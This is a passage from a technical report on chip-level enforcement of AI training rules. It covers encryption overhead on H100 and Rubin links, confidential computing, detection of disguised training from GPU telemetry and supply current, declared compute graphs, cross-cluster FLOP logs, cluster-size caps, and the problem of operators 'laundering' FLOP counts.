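An interlock that processes data more slowly than its link carries it would leave expensive accelerators waiting. Petrie and Aarne put the traffic on an H100 at about 3 terabytes per second between the accelerator and its memory (HBM), 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over the PCIe route to the wider network. An interlock between the accelerator and its memory would therefore have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one on the PCIe route.

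Encryption adds to the work. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM, a standard method that keeps data secret and also reveals any changes to it. The AES part, with 256-bit keys, applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The check for changes takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the share of its computing power needed for encryption is:

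share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 × 10^12 | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| NVLink | 9 × 10^11 | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| PCIe | 1.28 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

(The printed calculation for PCIe uses the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but its answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.)

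If a share of computing power roughly equals the same share of cost, encrypting PCIe traffic would fit within the everyday allowance of 1–2%, and encrypting NVLink traffic would fit within the 5% allowance for regulation. Encrypting HBM traffic would need about the 20% allowed with high-level political backing. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. The delay can also be small, because the hardware can do most of the AES work before the data arrives and then combine the result with the data in one quick step.

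Checking only a random sample of the traffic would take less computation. The sender would attach an apparent signature to every block of data, but only some would be real, on a schedule that an attacker couldn't predict. If one block in N had a real signature, the cryptography would take about one Nth as much computation. However, the data would no longer be secret, and an attacker would have some chance of changing a block unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne warn that this makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

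The H100 figures are also out of date. According to VentureBeat, NVLink bandwidth per GPU rose from 1.8 TB/s on Blackwell to 3.6 TB/s on its successor, Rubin, and HBM bandwidth rose from about 8 to 22 TB/s. An interlock on Rubin's NVLink would have to carry four times as much traffic as one on the H100's, and an interlock on its HBM would have to carry about seven times as much. A passive meter wouldn't need upgrading so often. To limit the redesign work, Petrie and Aarne would give the secure processor access to a simple buffer and control of the encryption hardware, and leave the rest of the high-speed logic to the chip or network designer.

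### Two accelerators with built-in monitors

Researchers have already built accelerators with a small security monitor, though for a different purpose. The best example is Graphcore's GC200, to which Microsoft and the British chipmaker added experimental security features in 2020. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the result. A separate security chip, based on an ordinary microcontroller, manages the accelerator's keys and attests to the job the accelerator is running. Encryption blocks between the PCIe connection and the computing cores handle 32 GB/s in each direction.

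The additions took up less than 1% of the Graphcore accelerator chip and slowed standard training jobs by less than 5% in tests on a development board. Each of the four encryption blocks handled 16 GB/s. At that speed, covering an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 56 blocks, and covering its HBM traffic would take nearly 190. The Graphcore result is therefore good evidence that an interlock on PCIe would add little overhead, but much weaker evidence that one beside the memory would.

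The security chip could also end a job. A dedicated wire carried security alarms to it from the accelerator, for example when incoming data failed its authenticity check. The chip could then wipe the accelerator's memory, disable the keys and reset the accelerator. A guard would do much the same on finding a disallowed run, but the trigger would be a broken training rule instead of a security alarm.

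The compiler for Graphcore's accelerator also fixes every calculation and data transfer before the job starts, so a hash of the program identifies the whole computation. A guard on the chip could therefore, in principle, approve or reject a program in advance. On a GPU, software on the host stays in control while the job runs, so a guard would have to monitor the job throughout.

The prototype left the links between accelerators unencrypted, and the connection to the security chip was open to physical attack. Vaswani and colleagues proposed fixing both in a later generation by encrypting the links and moving the security chip's functions onto the accelerator die. They also said the system needed much more work before production.

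*sNPU*, a 2024 paper by Feng, Feng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies a similar idea to the small AI accelerators inside phone chips. They built a prototype on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip used to test designs. Before a protected task starts, a small trusted program checks that the hash of the task's code matches the expected value and that the driver has assigned the right arrangement of cores. The design added less than 1% to the hardware and almost nothing to running time, whereas existing protections could slow tasks by up to 20%.

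This is a low-overhead way to admit only approved code. But the monitor checks only tasks that a user has marked as secure, and other tasks run without any software checks. To block disallowed training, a monitor would have to focus on tasks that the operator would rather not have checked.

### What Nvidia's confidential computing does now

Nvidia's confidential computing is much closer to deployment at scale. It is meant to protect a customer's model and data from whoever runs the server. Nvidia (2025) listed two main arrangements in its August release notes. One protected a single GPU, with data passing through a "bounce buffer", a staging area in the host's memory. The other, protected PCIe, covered eight GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The vendor Super Protocol (2026) notes that protected PCIe leaves the NVLink traffic between those GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell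 systems can secure groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including all of NVLink. The system is in production, and Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia announced a confidential computing mode for existing Grace Blackwell systems, the kind in the older Blackwell NVL72 racks, only on 21 October 2026. According to Super Protocol, customers who use this mode must build and secure the host's operating system and all the other software themselves.

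Nvidia says performance in the protected mode is up to 98% of an unsecured system's, so the loss is at least 2%. Its benchmarks for this figure are for inference (running a finished model), and a large training run could lose more because its chips exchange so much data. The 2025 operations guide lists other drawbacks. Customers lose GPUDirect RDMA, which normally moves data directly between GPU memory and the network, and the features that let several jobs share a GPU. The protected mode also blocks some developer tools and makes certain timing measurements inaccurate.

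In 2024, Petrie and colleagues' main open question about encrypting connections was whether the overhead would be too high if all traffic between accelerators were encrypted. Nvidia's Rubin largely settles this for NVLink, which Nvidia says has a bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s. Nvidia put the encryption into a commercial product because customers wanted to protect their models, without any training rule requiring it. A guard would still need Nvidia to give it either access to the data before encryption or control of the keys.

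Customers can also choose not to use the protected mode, while a guard would have to be on all the time. The operations guide describes one existing control that depends on attestation. It is a "ready" setting that records whether the system has passed its checks. If someone turns it off after attestation, the GPU driver won't load until the customer resets the virtual machine. But the driver manages this setting, and the driver is software that the operator or customer installs. A guard against disallowed training would have to make the same decision in hardware or signed firmware that the operator couldn't replace.

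## Working out what the chip is computing

A well-placed secure processor would receive an accurate copy of everything sent to the accelerator. Most of it would be instructions to multiply matrices. Both rules depend on whether those multiplications are part of training a model, which is hard to tell from the instructions alone.

Matrix multiplication dominates the computation in large neural networks, whatever people use them for. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) recorded the kernels that eight AMD accelerators ran while training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. Inference runs the same forward pass, so a kernel from a training run can be identical to one from a chatbot answering a question.

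Broader measures of the workload don't reliably show whether a chip is training either. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. It is low when a model writes text one token at a time, because the chip has to read all the weights for every token. It is high during training because the chip processes many tokens at once, but the same is true when a model reads a long prompt. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 (35%) fell within training's range.

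Training differs from other workloads in its repeating cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, with chips exchanging gradients in each cycle. Rahman and Tajdari stress that the backward pass makes training on a given number of tokens take about three times as much energy as inference on them, and that no disguise can remove this difference. A monitor can use the ratio directly only if it has a trustworthy token count, because a chip training on a third as many tokens uses about the same energy as one doing inference.

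Even a perfect detector of weight updates would miss inference that produces data for training, such as synthetic data or a model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. To count this inference, the processor would have to track whether the output was later used in training.

### Evidence from the chip and its surroundings

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that a secure processor could use.

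| Source | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | The requested operations and their order | Reliable only if the accelerator runs the kernels it receives |
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure, its weights and how they change | Contains the developer's most valuable secrets |
| Network traffic | How chips divide a job and share results | Misses work that stays on one chip |
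| Performance counters | Totals of FLOP, memory accesses and link use | Detailed readings can slow the job badly |
| Power use | The rough type of workload and its rhythm | Gives little detail |

Current tools for reading performance counters in detail are unsuitable for constant use, although the counters themselves look ideal for a compute rule. Kurzynski and colleagues could collect only two or three counters at a time, and doing so forced the accelerator to run its kernels one after another. This changed the job being measured, because normal training overlaps computation with communication. Rahman and Tajdari cite another monitoring system, WAVE, whose profiling tool added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. These are debugging tools, and a chip designer who wanted only a few running totals could presumably provide them with far less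 overhead.

Nvidia's management library, NVML, already reports a GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and a few similar readings. Software can collect this basic telemetry every second without measurably slowing the work. The readings don't include the model's weights or data, which makes them easier for developers to accept.

Using several sources makes cheating harder, because an operator has to keep all of them consistent. Rahman and Tajdari found an example when they plugged a desktop computer into a cheap power meter. With ordinary workloads, the whole computer used on average 68–80 watts more than its GPU reported. With several of the disguised training runs, the gap was 180–230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy, which didn't show up in the GPU's own telemetry.

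### Logs, scans and restricted software

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to turn such evidence into a judgement about a workload. The simplest is to keep a log and have people audit it, as in Shavit's scheme of memory snapshots. The log could also include the kernels and the network traffic. To protect trade secrets, the chip could release the log only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or only after a delay. But skilled engineers might need a long time to check that a workload wasn't designed to hide a violation, and the training run would usually be over by then.

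Automatic scanning would be faster and would not require developers to change their software. The secure processor would classify each job by comparing its clock cycles, power use, memory patterns and communication with those of known workloads. Petrie and Aarne also suggest having a language model review the logs on secure hardware at the site, so that nothing leaks out.

Any such classifier makes mistakes. If it flags permitted work, the developer may not want to reveal that work to show it was allowed. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer could instead build a small, harmless example that triggers the same error. Missed disallowed jobs are harder to fix, because an operator with a copy of the classifier can keep adjusting a job until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but that is difficult against a state and impossible under a treaty that requires the mechanism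 to be open. Inspectors could also keep old logs and scan them again with better classifiers. This should worry an operator who fears being exposed later, though it wouldn't stop the run.

Another approach is to let developers use the accelerator only through an approved programming framework. The framework could leave out functions needed for disallowed work, or require developers to state a model's size when they create it. That would avoid many false alarms, because developers could not write certain disallowed programs. They would have to adapt their work to the framework, though, and frontier developers often write their own kernels to gain speed. Basing the framework on PyTorch would save effort but could bring in vulnerabilities, since its programmers did not design it to restrain users.

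### Declaring the computation

Petrie and Aarne discuss compute graphs in the most detail. Developers would declare the operations in their workload, and the secure processor would check that the declaration is true and that the declared work follows the rule.

Each entry in the declaration would describe one operation on a block of data, or one transfer between chips. For example, an entry might record that the accelerator multiplied the matrix in block A by the matrix in block B and stored the result in block C, along with the matrices' dimensions and number format. Together, the entries would form a graph that a checker could use to trace any block of data back through all the steps that produced it.

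Training should be much easier to recognise in such a graph than in a list of kernels. During training, the chip calculates each new set of weights from the previous set and the latest gradients, so a chain of updates runs through the whole graph. This chain is absent during inference because the weights stay the same from one batch to the next. The graph also shows whether text generated by one model was used to train another. However, inference also produces data that keeps changing, such as stored results for earlier tokens, and the checker would need a reliable way to tell this data from weights.

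In a static declaration, the developer describes the entire computation before it starts. The secure processor can analyse the declaration, refuse the run if it breaks the rule, and otherwise check that the accelerator runs the declared computation. This is the better option for blocking, since a disallowed run would never begin. It works for a fixed number of inference steps on a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. It doesn't work well for mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek V3, because the data determine which experts handle each token, so the developer can't declare those choices in advance.

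With a dynamic declaration, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, so the declaration can include the path each token took through the model. The secure processor checks the operations, adds them to a log and periodically tests the log against the rule.

Dynamic declaration also avoids a theoretical limit on analysing programs. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, if a program trains a model until its error falls below some target, an analyser can't in general work out in advance how many steps that will take, or whether the program will ever stop. A log of what ran is a finite list with every choice already made, so a checker can add up the operations.

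The theorem limits static checking only if the checker must give the right answer for every possible program. A secure processor could instead refuse any program it couldn't analyse, or require a stated maximum number of training steps, though this would mean rejecting some legitimate programs. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much the limit matters for real accelerator workloads.

Checking a log, on the other hand, allows some disallowed work to happen before the check. If the processors in the example cluster checked their logs once an hour, the cluster could perform up to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP between checks. That is negligible compared with a 10^26 FLOP ceiling, but it is nearly half the compute used to train GPT-3 and enough for a lot of fine-tuning. Enforcing a ban on continuing training past an evaluation would therefore require more frequent checks.

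### Checking that the declaration is true

If the secure processor can rely on the accelerator to run the kernels it receives, it can read the operations directly from the kernels. If not, it can recalculate a random part of each result. This is cheap for matrix multiplication, because each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If a fraction f of the numbers are wrong and the processor checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one error is:

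P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, 300 checks would find an error about 95% of the time. A result with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million numbers, so the processor would recalculate only three in every million. If the accelerator had done an entirely different calculation, nearly every number would be wrong, and one or two checks would be enough. But if only one number in 100,000 were wrong, 300 checks would find an error only about 0.3% of the time.

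The check also has to allow for rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, so an honest result may not match exactly. The processor must also read the inputs and outputs before the accelerator overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that preventing these vulnerabilities might mean banning some of the overlapping operations that make training efficient.

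Even if a result is correct, the accelerator could also have used its spare time for undeclared work. An interlock that blocks undeclared kernels would make this harder. Baker and colleagues describe an outside check in which inspectors use measurements such as power consumption to estimate how much computing a site should have done, then compare the estimate with the declared total. They list as unsolved the central problem of confirming that a cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed, given the kernels and data that pass between chips.

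Someone would also have to maintain the list of operations that developers can declare. The list could be fairly short, since accelerators spend most of their time on a few kinds of arithmetic. But engineers regularly combine several operations into one faster kernel. FlashAttention, for example, is a widely used kernel that performs the steps of the attention mechanism together. The checker would need a trustworthy description of each new combination.

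### How large the log would be

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process 10 kernels a second and that each would take 1 kilobyte to describe. A log of these descriptions would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for one chip and 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. Over the 29-day example run, the log for all 100,000 chips would reach 2.5 petabytes, or 25 gigabytes per chip. With a million chips, it would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, which they say is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

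Ten kernels a second is probably much too low. At the useful rate assumed earlier for an H100, each kernel would have to average 4 × 10^13 FLOP, about the work of multiplying two 27,000 × 27,000 matrices. Many kernels in a real job are far smaller.

Measurements also point to a higher figure. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100. Reading a 512-token prompt took 850 kernels and 22 milliseconds, or about 39,000 kernels a second. A mixture-of-experts model reached about 53,000 a second at the same prompt length. The Llama model's kernel count barely depended on prompt length, so its rate fell to about 1,500 a second on an 8,192-token prompt, which took 586 milliseconds. These figures are for inference on small models. Training processes a lot of data in each kernel, so its rate is probably closer to 1,500 than to 39,000.

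| Kernels per second | Log per chip | Log for 100,000 chips | Stored per chip after 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s | 25 GB |
| 1,500 | 1.5 MB/s | 150 GB/s | 3.8 TB |
| 39,000 | 39 MB/s | 3.9 TB/s | 98 TB |

The log should compress well, though, because accelerators run the same kernels many times. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 8,475 kernel launches but only 77 different kernel names while the small Llama model generated ten tokens. The secure processor could store each kernel's description once and refer to it by number afterwards. It would still have to record which blocks of data each launch used.

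CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it with a single command, could reduce the log further. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that it made a 7-billion-parameter model generate text about 26% faster on an H100, so developers already have a reason to use it. Each token then took 11.8 milliseconds, so a log with one entry per replay would need only about 85 entries a second. But CUDA Graphs typically needs fixed data sizes and a fixed order of operations, so it has the same problem with mixtures of experts as static declaration.

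Even with good compression, no single secure processor could hold and analyse the graph for an entire cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each processor examine its own part and pass on a short summary, perhaps whenever the developer saves a checkpoint. For some rules, such as a limit on FLOP, the processors might only need to share a running tally.

### Recognising training from telemetry and power

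Declared graphs for whole clusters are still only proposals, but researchers have tested automatic scanning on real hardware. Three studies from 2026 give a reasonable idea of how well scanning works on small jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari collected NVML readings from nine models of Nvidia GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, and 421 of the training runs were disguised in some way. Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. It was also more than 99% accurate on GPU models that it had no examples of.

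The researchers then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Some early disguises escaped detection almost every time, but once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Disguises missing from the training examples are a fairer test for enforcement. Among these, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, but only 43% of the hardest family, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with a lot of inference and exploited details of an earlier classifier.

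The multi-GPU result matters more for a compute ceiling, since no large run fits on one chip. But it comes from servers with at most eight GPUs, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for thousands. The study also assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, which a secure processor could ensure.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second, so they did not have to rely on the GPU's own readings. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It did almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a practical sensor could be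 much simpler.

The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Its speed is limited mostly by memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power use briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 examples of disguised training using four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy without giving it any examples of that strategy, and it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. For the fourth, again light fine-tuning mixed with inference, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 48–88%. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

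Disguise also reduced training speed, by 28–69% on the four models with reported figures. At the upper end, a developer would need about three times as long, or three times as many chips, to train on the same data. That would matter a great deal to a company racing to train a frontier model, but much less to someone doing a small amount of fine-tuning.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during the work that an operator had declared and used a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector was given no examples of training. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The test used one H200 and a small model with 168 million parameters. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of hidden training, across five types of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all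 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds.

The weak point is the reference recording. If it leaves out some declared work, the detector usually raises false alarms on that work, which makes the fault easy to notice. With no idle time in the reference, for example, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising the false alarms that would alert inspectors to the fault. Even a small amount of training in part of the reference was enough to cause this. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly run known training to test the detector. The test runs have to resemble permitted work closely, because a detector with a corrupted reference may still catch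 obvious training.

An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work that was missing from the reference triggered alarms almost continuously, and so did training runs that discarded every weight update and therefore trained nothing.

Kimpson also tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. On the new recordings, the version trained to resist disguises labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The original version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both studies used the same model of GPU and the same type of probe, although their workloads and sampling rates differed. High accuracy in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would work in a data centre running many models at once.

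### False alarms on 100,000 chips

In the continuous test, Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If that rate held across a cluster of 100,000 chips, the cluster would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The true false-alarm rate could be very different. The single alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, and there were no alarms during the 0.475 hours of declared inference. When no alarms occur in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, which here is 6.3 an hour. For 100,000 chips doing inference, the data are compatible with anything from no false alarms to 630,000 an hour. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% of 30-second windows, 100,000 chips doing permitted work would produce about 370,000 false flags an hour. A less sensitive classifier would produce fewer false flags but miss more training.

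A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a monitor could improve its accuracy by waiting until many chips had looked suspicious for a long time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied this in simulation, using one power meter for a whole facility. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

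Pooling removes random errors but not errors that all the chips share. If inference on a newly installed model resembles training, every chip running that model may raise an alarm at once, which would look just like a large training run. The published classifier made this kind of error when it flagged prompt reading every time, and using more chips or waiting longer would not have corrected it.

Inspectors can cope with a fairly high error rate because they can ignore isolated alarms, look into clusters that keep producing them, and ask the operator for logs or an explanation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Automatic blocking leaves no time for these checks. Chips in a large job wait for one another, so wrongly halting one can hold up thousands.

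If a detector acted on each chip's alarms, limiting wrongful halts to one a day on 100,000 chips would mean allowing only one false alarm per 2.4 million chip-hours, a rate about 270,000 times lower than one per 8.8 chip-hours. An operator could test for this by running the detector with blocking switched off. By the same 3/T rule, three days without a false alarm across the whole cluster would show it with 95% confidence, but only for the workloads that ran during those days. Each new model or software change could bring the false alarms back. A declared graph is a better basis for automatic blocking, if engineers can make one work at this scale, because the processor would check a record of the operations instead of inferring them from their side effects. Power and telemetry readings could then alert inspectors when the chip's behaviour doesn't match the record.

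## Counting operations across a cluster and stopping at the threshold

To enforce a compute ceiling, the secure processors need only track how many operations, across all chips, could have influenced each block of data, such as a set of weights. They don't need most of the compute graph. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to keep this count current while a cluster runs, but nobody has published a working version.

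Petrie and Aarne attach the count of operations to the data itself, so that it follows the data from chip to chip. They do this because ordinary accounting, though it would be simpler, depends on the developer's honesty. A developer with its own data centre could report 80% of its computing as inference when a single training run was using all of it, or report the stages of one long run as several unrelated jobs.

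### A log that travels with the data

The scheme assumes that each interlock can already count its own accelerator's FLOP, for example from kernels or performance counters. It then works like this:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off, long enough for its memory to lose its contents, and then on again.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session ID and starts a log with a single entry, its own ID with a count of zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
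3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the interlock sends its entire log first.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total for the data on a chip is the sum of all the entries in its log. When that sum reaches the ceiling, the secure processor blocks further work.

Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does some work and sends the result to chip B, which does more work and sends its result back.

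| Event | With a single running tally | With a log for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B has {A: 2,000} |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, or 3,000 |

The true total is 3,000 FLOP. With a single tally, A would count its own first 2,000 FLOP twice, and the error would compound with every further exchange. The log also gives each chip the total for the whole run, of which its own count is only a small part. In the example run, every chip ends up with about 100,000 entries of 10^21 FLOP each, which add up to 10^26.

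In each entry, Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count, and one bit to mark whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 8 × 10^28, far more operations than any single chip will ever perform. At 28 bytes per source, a log of a million sources is 28 megabytes, which they round to 30. The example cluster's log would be 2.8 megabytes.

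They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. It would matter more for small messages, since a 2.8-megabyte log sent ahead of 10 megabytes of data adds 28% to the traffic. Restarts would also lengthen the log, because each one creates new session IDs. If Meta had switched all 16,000 chips off and on after each of the 466 stops in its Llama 3 run, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 210 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of chips, and a long run would probably need something like this.

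Streaming complicates the third step because an accelerator often starts sending a result before it has finished computing it. Work done after the log is sent could still affect the rest of the result, so the interlock adds a margin to its own count in advance. If the accelerator uses up the margin before the transfer ends, the interlock stops the transfer. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is over, so that another chip's work can't contribute to the result without being counted.

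The margin makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each source instead of adding successive counts. A margin of one second at an H100's peak rate would be 10^15 FLOP per chip, or 10^20 FLOP across 100,000 chips, which is a millionth of the ceiling.

The counts are also slightly out of date, because an interlock has only the figures sent with the latest data. In ordinary training, the whole cluster combines its gradients at every step. With ten-second steps, the example cluster could perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP not yet recorded in every log, or 0.0004% of the ceiling.

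### Too much counted, and too little

The log covers everything that could have influenced the data, which is more than any legal definition of training compute includes. Suppose a developer uses a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP to write training text for a smaller model. The EU guidelines would not count that 9 × 10^25 FLOP toward the smaller model. The chips training the smaller model would add all of it to their count, leaving only 10^25 FLOP before they reached the ceiling.

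If a model's training compute counts toward the total for every model it helps train, developers can't use distillation to get around the ceiling. But developers now use existing models to write or filter the data for new ones, so each new model's total would include the compute of every earlier model that contributed to it. Eventually even a small model would start out over the limit, so somebody would have to decide when earlier models' compute stops counting.

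Work can also go uncounted if no chip ever sends on its results. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. If a chip fails 90 times and then sends 10 good attempts, its count includes the failures, because the counter has been running since the chip was switched on. But a chip that produced only failures, and so sent nothing, would add nothing to the total. The European Commission counts the failures in both cases. The undercount is probably small where each chip makes many attempts, since few chips would fail every time.

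### Encryption keys that define the cluster

Unrelated jobs cause another kind of overcounting. If ten separate jobs of 10^25 FLOP all exchanged even a little data, their logs would merge and each job would appear to have reached 10^26. The secure processors therefore need to control which chips can communicate. Petrie and Aarne propose doing this with encryption keys when the cluster starts up:

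1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique ID for each device.
2. Each secure processor works out from this declaration which devices it must send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key to encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key, so that only those recipients can read it, and sends it to them.
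6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into their decryption hardware and can then receive data.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so a cluster of 100,000 devices needs 100,000 keys. If every device communicated with every other, a separate key for each pair would require about 5 billion keys. However, anyone who compromised one device would obtain the session keys of all the devices that send to it, and could read or forge their traffic. To make forgery harder, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of what it had sent, using a private key that it never shares.

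Some network switches, such as those with Nvidia's SHARP technology, also run calculations on the data passing through them. These switches would need their own secure processors, because they would have to decrypt the data first and encrypt the results afterwards.

The choice in the third step has political consequences. If an outside authority must approve connections, it gets a record of every cluster before work begins, and it could attach limits on bandwidth or time. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency could help international coordination. The stored table requires no such reporting. The chip's manufacturer would normally supply the table, but under a treaty each party that monitors the factory could publish its own version for others to compare.

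### Capping the number of linked chips

Regulators could also use these keys to limit the size of a cluster without counting FLOP. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", an idea from RAND's 2024 working paper, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data and won't communicate with more than a certain number of them. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, could raise the cap.

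Either version limits the speed of training but not the total computation. At the useful rate assumed earlier, about 7,900 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. A cap of 7,900 chips would therefore keep one-year runs below the ceiling, but a developer could reach the ceiling by training for longer. With chips five times as fast, the cap would have to be about 1,600, so regulators would need to lower it for each new generation of hardware.

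Replacing broken chips, which operators of large clusters have to do regularly, is another difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to be hardest with fixed sets. They also point out that a few compromised devices might be enough to join groups that a limit on cluster size is supposed to keep separate, whereas many other mechanisms require an attacker to compromise every chip it wants to misuse.

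Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype of a related mechanism that limits traffic between groups of chips. It works because copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training but nothing during inference. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that training would require roughly 10^11 bytes a second in and out of each group, while inference on a group of 72 GPUs would require about 10^6.

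The prototype ran on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model. Training sent 1–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, which leaves little margin below the proposed limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that. It would also need protected hardware, because the prototype's monitor is ordinary software whose readings the operator could easily falsify.

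The prototype distinguishes training from inference well on four GPUs, but it doesn't cover every kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it on reinforcement learning or light fine-tuning, which need less communication because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and light fine-tuning updates only a small fraction of the weights. The limit also has no effect on training that fits inside one group.

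### When earlier results return as outside data

Switching a chip off clears its memory and its count. An operator could save a partly trained model outside the cluster, restart the chips and reload the model with the counters at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering", and preventing it is probably the hardest part of the scheme.

The scheme can allow honest restarts. When data leaves the cluster, the secure processors can attach a signed certificate containing the full log. A developer recovering from a hardware failure could load the checkpoint with its certificate, and the count would continue from where it stopped. The processors treat data without a certificate as unknown outside data.

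The processors can't refuse all unknown data, because training text and users' questions also come from outside. They also can't recognise a smuggled model by its size, because the 500-billion-parameter model in the example run takes up only one terabyte, while the run's 33 trillion tokens take up 66 terabytes at two bytes per token.

One solution is to audit the incoming data. The interlock logs a hash of the data and its amount. An auditor inspects the same data and signs a statement that it is of human origin, and anyone can then check that the hashes match. The auditor could examine a random sample. If 1.5% of the data were model weights, a sample of 300 pieces would include some of them about 99% of the time. Sampling only helps if the auditor can recognise weights when they see them, and it is much harder to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of text. Petrie and Aarne suggest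 verifying the data's sources, which seems more promising than judging the text itself.

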